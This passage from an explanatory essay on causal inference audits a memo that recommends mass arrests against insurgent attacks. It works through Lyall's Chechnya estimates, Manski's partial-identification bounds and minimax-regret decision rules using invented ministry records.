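The advisor ran no analysis of its own, so the auditor compares the specifications within its sources. Lyall reports four main models, with and without the matching variables as controls and with and without Grozny, the Chechen capital. The estimates are 0.52, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.58 fewer attacks per village, all statistically significant. The memo passes this check because the 24% is not unusually favourable among his results. But all four models share the 90-day window and the assumption about trends, so their agreement doesn't test either one. The Bangladeshi result is less stable. A model designed for counts, without the fixed effects, showed no clear effect of local deaths (a 5% increase in protests, with an interval from −4% to +15%).

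The last step is to check whether the verdict follows from the estimates. It wouldn't, even if every estimate were correct. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for applying a result to a new situation based on an untenable assumption, often that the two situations are alike in some respect. In his main example, drug regulators assume that patients outside a trial resemble the volunteers in it, that treatment works the same way in ordinary practice, and that short-term measures predict long-term health. The advisor's reasoning relies on the same three kinds of assumption when it moves from Chechen villages to another country's districts, from shelling to arrests, and from 90 days to a year. Lyall himself warns against extrapolating beyond the 90 days.

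The sentence "No study has proved that mass arrests would backfire here" doesn't fill these gaps, because no study has proved that they would work here either. Manski finds the same reasoning in Milton Friedman's 1955 argument for school vouchers. Friedman dismissed possible objections as unproven and so treated vouchers as the better policy by default. A defender of public schools could have dismissed the case for vouchers in the same way, with equally little evidence.

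### What the ministry's own records could show

The ministry has some evidence on this policy from its own country. In its records, which are invented for this example, the police made mass arrests in half of the districts last year. Over the next three months, 60% of those districts had at least one attack, compared with 40% of the others. The districts with mass arrests were thus 20 percentage points more likely to have an attack, but the police may have chosen districts that were already more dangerous.

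Manski showed in 1990 how much such records can establish without any assumption about how the police chose. The average effect is the difference between the share of all districts that would have an attack if every district had mass arrests and the share that would if none did. The records show outcomes with mass arrests only for the districts that had them, and outcomes without mass arrests only for the rest.

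- Arrests everywhere: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (unknown share), which lies between 0.3 and 0.8.
- Arrests nowhere: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (unknown share), which lies between 0.2 and 0.7.

The two unknowns are the share of districts without arrests that would have had an attack if arrests had been made, and the share of districts with arrests that would have had an attack if none had been made. Nobody can observe either share, but each must be between 0 and 1. The effect is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and at most 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the general derivation for a yes-or-no policy and a yes-or-no outcome.

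This is partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Without the records, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The records halve that range, but a range calculated this way is always one unit wide and includes zero. Records from 20,000 districts would not narrow it, because they would lack the same half of the outcomes.

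Only assumptions can narrow the range further. A plausible one is that the police made arrests where attacks were more likely anyway. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls this kind of assumption monotone treatment selection. Here it means that the districts with arrests would have been at least as likely to have an attack as the other districts, whether both groups had arrests or neither did. The first unknown share can then be no higher than 0.6 and the second no lower than 0.4. With arrests everywhere, at most 60% of districts would have an attack, and with arrests nowhere, at least 40% would. The upper limit on the effect falls from +0.6 to +0.2, while the lower limit stays at −0.4.

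Both parts of the assumption matter. If the auditor assumes only that the chosen districts would have been more dangerous without arrests, the upper limit is +0.2 for the districts where the police made arrests but +0.4 for the whole country.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For these records, the layers are:

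| Assumption | Average effect on the share of districts with an attack |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Police chose districts where attacks were likelier anyway | −0.4 to +0.2 |
| Attacks were likelier anyway, and arrests never provoke an attack | −0.4 to 0 |
| Attacks were likelier anyway, and arrests never prevent an attack | 0 to +0.2 |
| Police chose districts by lot | +0.2 |

The third and fourth rows settle the dispute between deterrence and backlash only by assuming the answer. The fifth contradicts what any police commander would say about how the force chooses targets. The second row has the strongest assumption the auditor can defend, and it doesn't show whether arrests increase or reduce attacks. It might have done so with different records. If only 30% of the districts with arrests had suffered an attack, the same assumption would have put the upper limit on the effect at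 −0.1, which would be evidence of deterrence.

A study by Manski and Daniel Nagin, which Manski summarizes, compared confining young offenders in Utah with treating them outside an institution. Its conclusion depended on what was assumed about how judges chose sentences. The records suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges had picked whichever sentence minimized it, but would reduce reoffending if judges had confined the offenders with the highest risk. The ministry's auditor can similarly ask commanders whether they chose districts where they expected arrests to work or districts where they expected trouble.

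But reporting only a range can waste information. *Instrumental Variables* points out that two datasets can produce the same range even though one shows a clear effect in a subgroup and the other doesn't. If the police had chosen 20 of the districts at random, the advisor should give the estimate for those 20 as well as the range for the country. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, worries instead that researchers too often report a precise effect for whichever subgroup allows one, even if it isn't the group that a policy would affect. The advisor answers both concerns by giving both results and stating clearly whom each describes.

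### The memo rewritten

A version that stays within the evidence could read:

> **Rewritten memo (constructed).** The evidence does not show whether mass arrests would reduce or increase attacks in this country. In Northern Ireland, the risk of new republican attacks rose after Britain detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial. Violence was already rising, so detention may not explain the whole increase. In Chechnya, Lyall found about 24% fewer recorded attacks in shelled villages than in similar villages over 90 days (95% interval: roughly 4% to 44%). The shelling caused that difference if, without it, both groups would have followed the same trend. Shelling villages is a war crime, and the study did not measure the effect of arrests. In our own records, 60% of districts with mass arrests and 40% of the others had an attack in the next three months. If police chose districts where attacks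 were already more likely, the effect of the arrests on the share of those districts attacked lies between a fall of 40 percentage points and a rise of 20. We cannot forecast the number of attacks after a year.

The new version is about twice as long, and most of the extra words state conditions. The main changes are in the verbs and in what each sentence is about:

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
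|---|---|
| A change over time in one place | "The risk rose after internment." |
| A comparison that depends on an assumption | "Shelled villages had fewer attacks, and shelling caused the difference if the trends would have matched." |
| Records that only partly identify the effect | "The effect lies between a fall of 40 points and a rise of 20." |
| A lottery that decided which districts got a programme | "The programme reduced attacks in these districts." |

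Careful verbs are not enough if the forecast or recommendation still assumes causation. An advisor could write that arrests "are associated with" fewer attacks and then forecast 38 attacks a month, which assumes that the association is an effect. The rewritten memo drops the forecast and the recommendation because the evidence supports neither.

### Deciding when the sign is unknown

The minister still has to act, but can rule out some options without considering the estimate. International human rights law prohibits arbitrary detention whether or not it reduces attacks, so if "mass arrests" means jailing people without individual grounds, the ministry should reject the policy.

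The estimate matters for lawful measures, such as sending extra investigators who arrest suspects on individual evidence. If the range for this measure is also −0.4 to +0.2, the ministry could err by rejecting a measure that would have cut the share of districts attacked by up to 40 percentage points, or by adopting one that raises it by up to 20.

Manski favours a rule called minimax regret for such choices. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision the ministry could have made if it had known the effect. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. When a planner can treat similar districts differently, the share that should get the new measure is

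largest possible gain / (largest possible gain + largest possible loss),

which here is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. If the measure turns out to work as well as possible, the ministry has forgone a gain of 0.4 in a third of the districts. If it turns out as badly as possible, the ministry has caused a loss of 0.2 in two-thirds of them. The regret is about 0.13 in both cases, and any other share would make one of them worse.

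This calculation counts only attacks, but arrests also cost money and put some innocent people in jail. If the ministry considers these harms, across all districts, as bad as attacks in an extra 30% of districts, the best case becomes a net gain of 0.1 and the worst a net loss of 0.5. The recommended share of districts then falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six. If the ministry considers the harms worse than attacks in an extra 40% of districts, the measure does more harm than good even in the best case, and the ministry can reject it without knowing whether it increases or reduces attacks.

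The rule is only one of several that Manski considers reasonable, and it requires weighing very different harms on a single scale. A minister willing to assign probabilities to the possible effects could instead choose the option with the best expected result. With harms weighed as simply as they are here, that would normally mean using the measure everywhere or nowhere.

The ministry should also consider how easily it can reverse each measure. It can lift a curfew quickly, but it can't undo a year that someone spent in jail by mistake, and people who joined a militant group in anger may not leave when the arrests stop. If two measures have similar ranges, the ministry has reason to prefer the one it can undo, and to set an end date so that the measure lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

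A staged trial limits the damage and produces evidence. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) gives an invented example of a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Pupils without it complete 2.7 grades in four years on average, and with it the average could be anything from 0 to 4. A planner using minimax regret would enrol (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%, of pupils, chosen at random. A year later, 90% of those enrolled have completed a grade, so their eventual average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9. The planner would then enrol (3.9 − 2.7) / (3.9 − 0.9), or 40%, of the next group. As further results arrive, the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

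A trial of security measures would be harder to run. Manski warns that the approach can fail when what happens to one unit affects others, and militants can move to the next district. The ministry could reduce that problem by choosing whole regions by lot. Each stage should probably last at least a year, given the evidence from Chechnya that revenge can take more than nine months.

People may also object to a lottery deciding who faces coercion. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance beforehand, as with random tax audits and airport screening. That is less persuasive for a curfew that lasts months. Where a curfew is already in force everywhere, the ministry could instead lift it region by region in random order. This would provide similar evidence without imposing new restrictions on anyone.

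### Do such audits favour inaction?

An official might complain that hardly any memo could pass this audit, so auditing becomes a respectable excuse for inaction. This can happen. Manski observes that decision-makers commonly put the burden of proof on the new policy, which treats adopting a bad measure as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. He sees no intrinsic reason for that. A ministry that judged every new measure by its worst case would be even more cautious, and would reject the extra investigators because they might increase attacks, however large the possible benefit.

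But the audit doesn't require either rule. "Mass arrests will increase attacks" is a causal claim too, and the memos that made it failed for much the same reasons as the original. The claim that present policy is working also needs evidence, so an audit may weaken the case for keeping a curfew already in force. And under minimax regret, the same uncertain range led to action, with a lawful measure used in two-thirds of districts.

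Manski rejects the related complaint that ministers need a single number. He repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when asked, and he sees no reason to think policymakers are less capable. By 2011, British agencies that proposed legislation had to give upper and lower limits for its costs and benefits as well as a central estimate. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) concludes that reporting unjustified certainty has appeal in limited contexts at most.

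Delay can do harm, and the ministry can estimate how much. If the original memo were right, mass arrests would prevent 12 attacks a month, so a two-day audit would allow about 0.8 attacks that the arrests would have prevented. If arrests caused 12 more attacks a month, the same two days would prevent 0.8, and stopping the policy would prevent 12 every month after that. A six-month audit would be much harder to defend. In an emergency, the auditor can write out the estimand and trace the main number on the first day. Those steps were enough to show that the 24% came from artillery fire. The auditor can complete the other checks while a reversible measure is in force.
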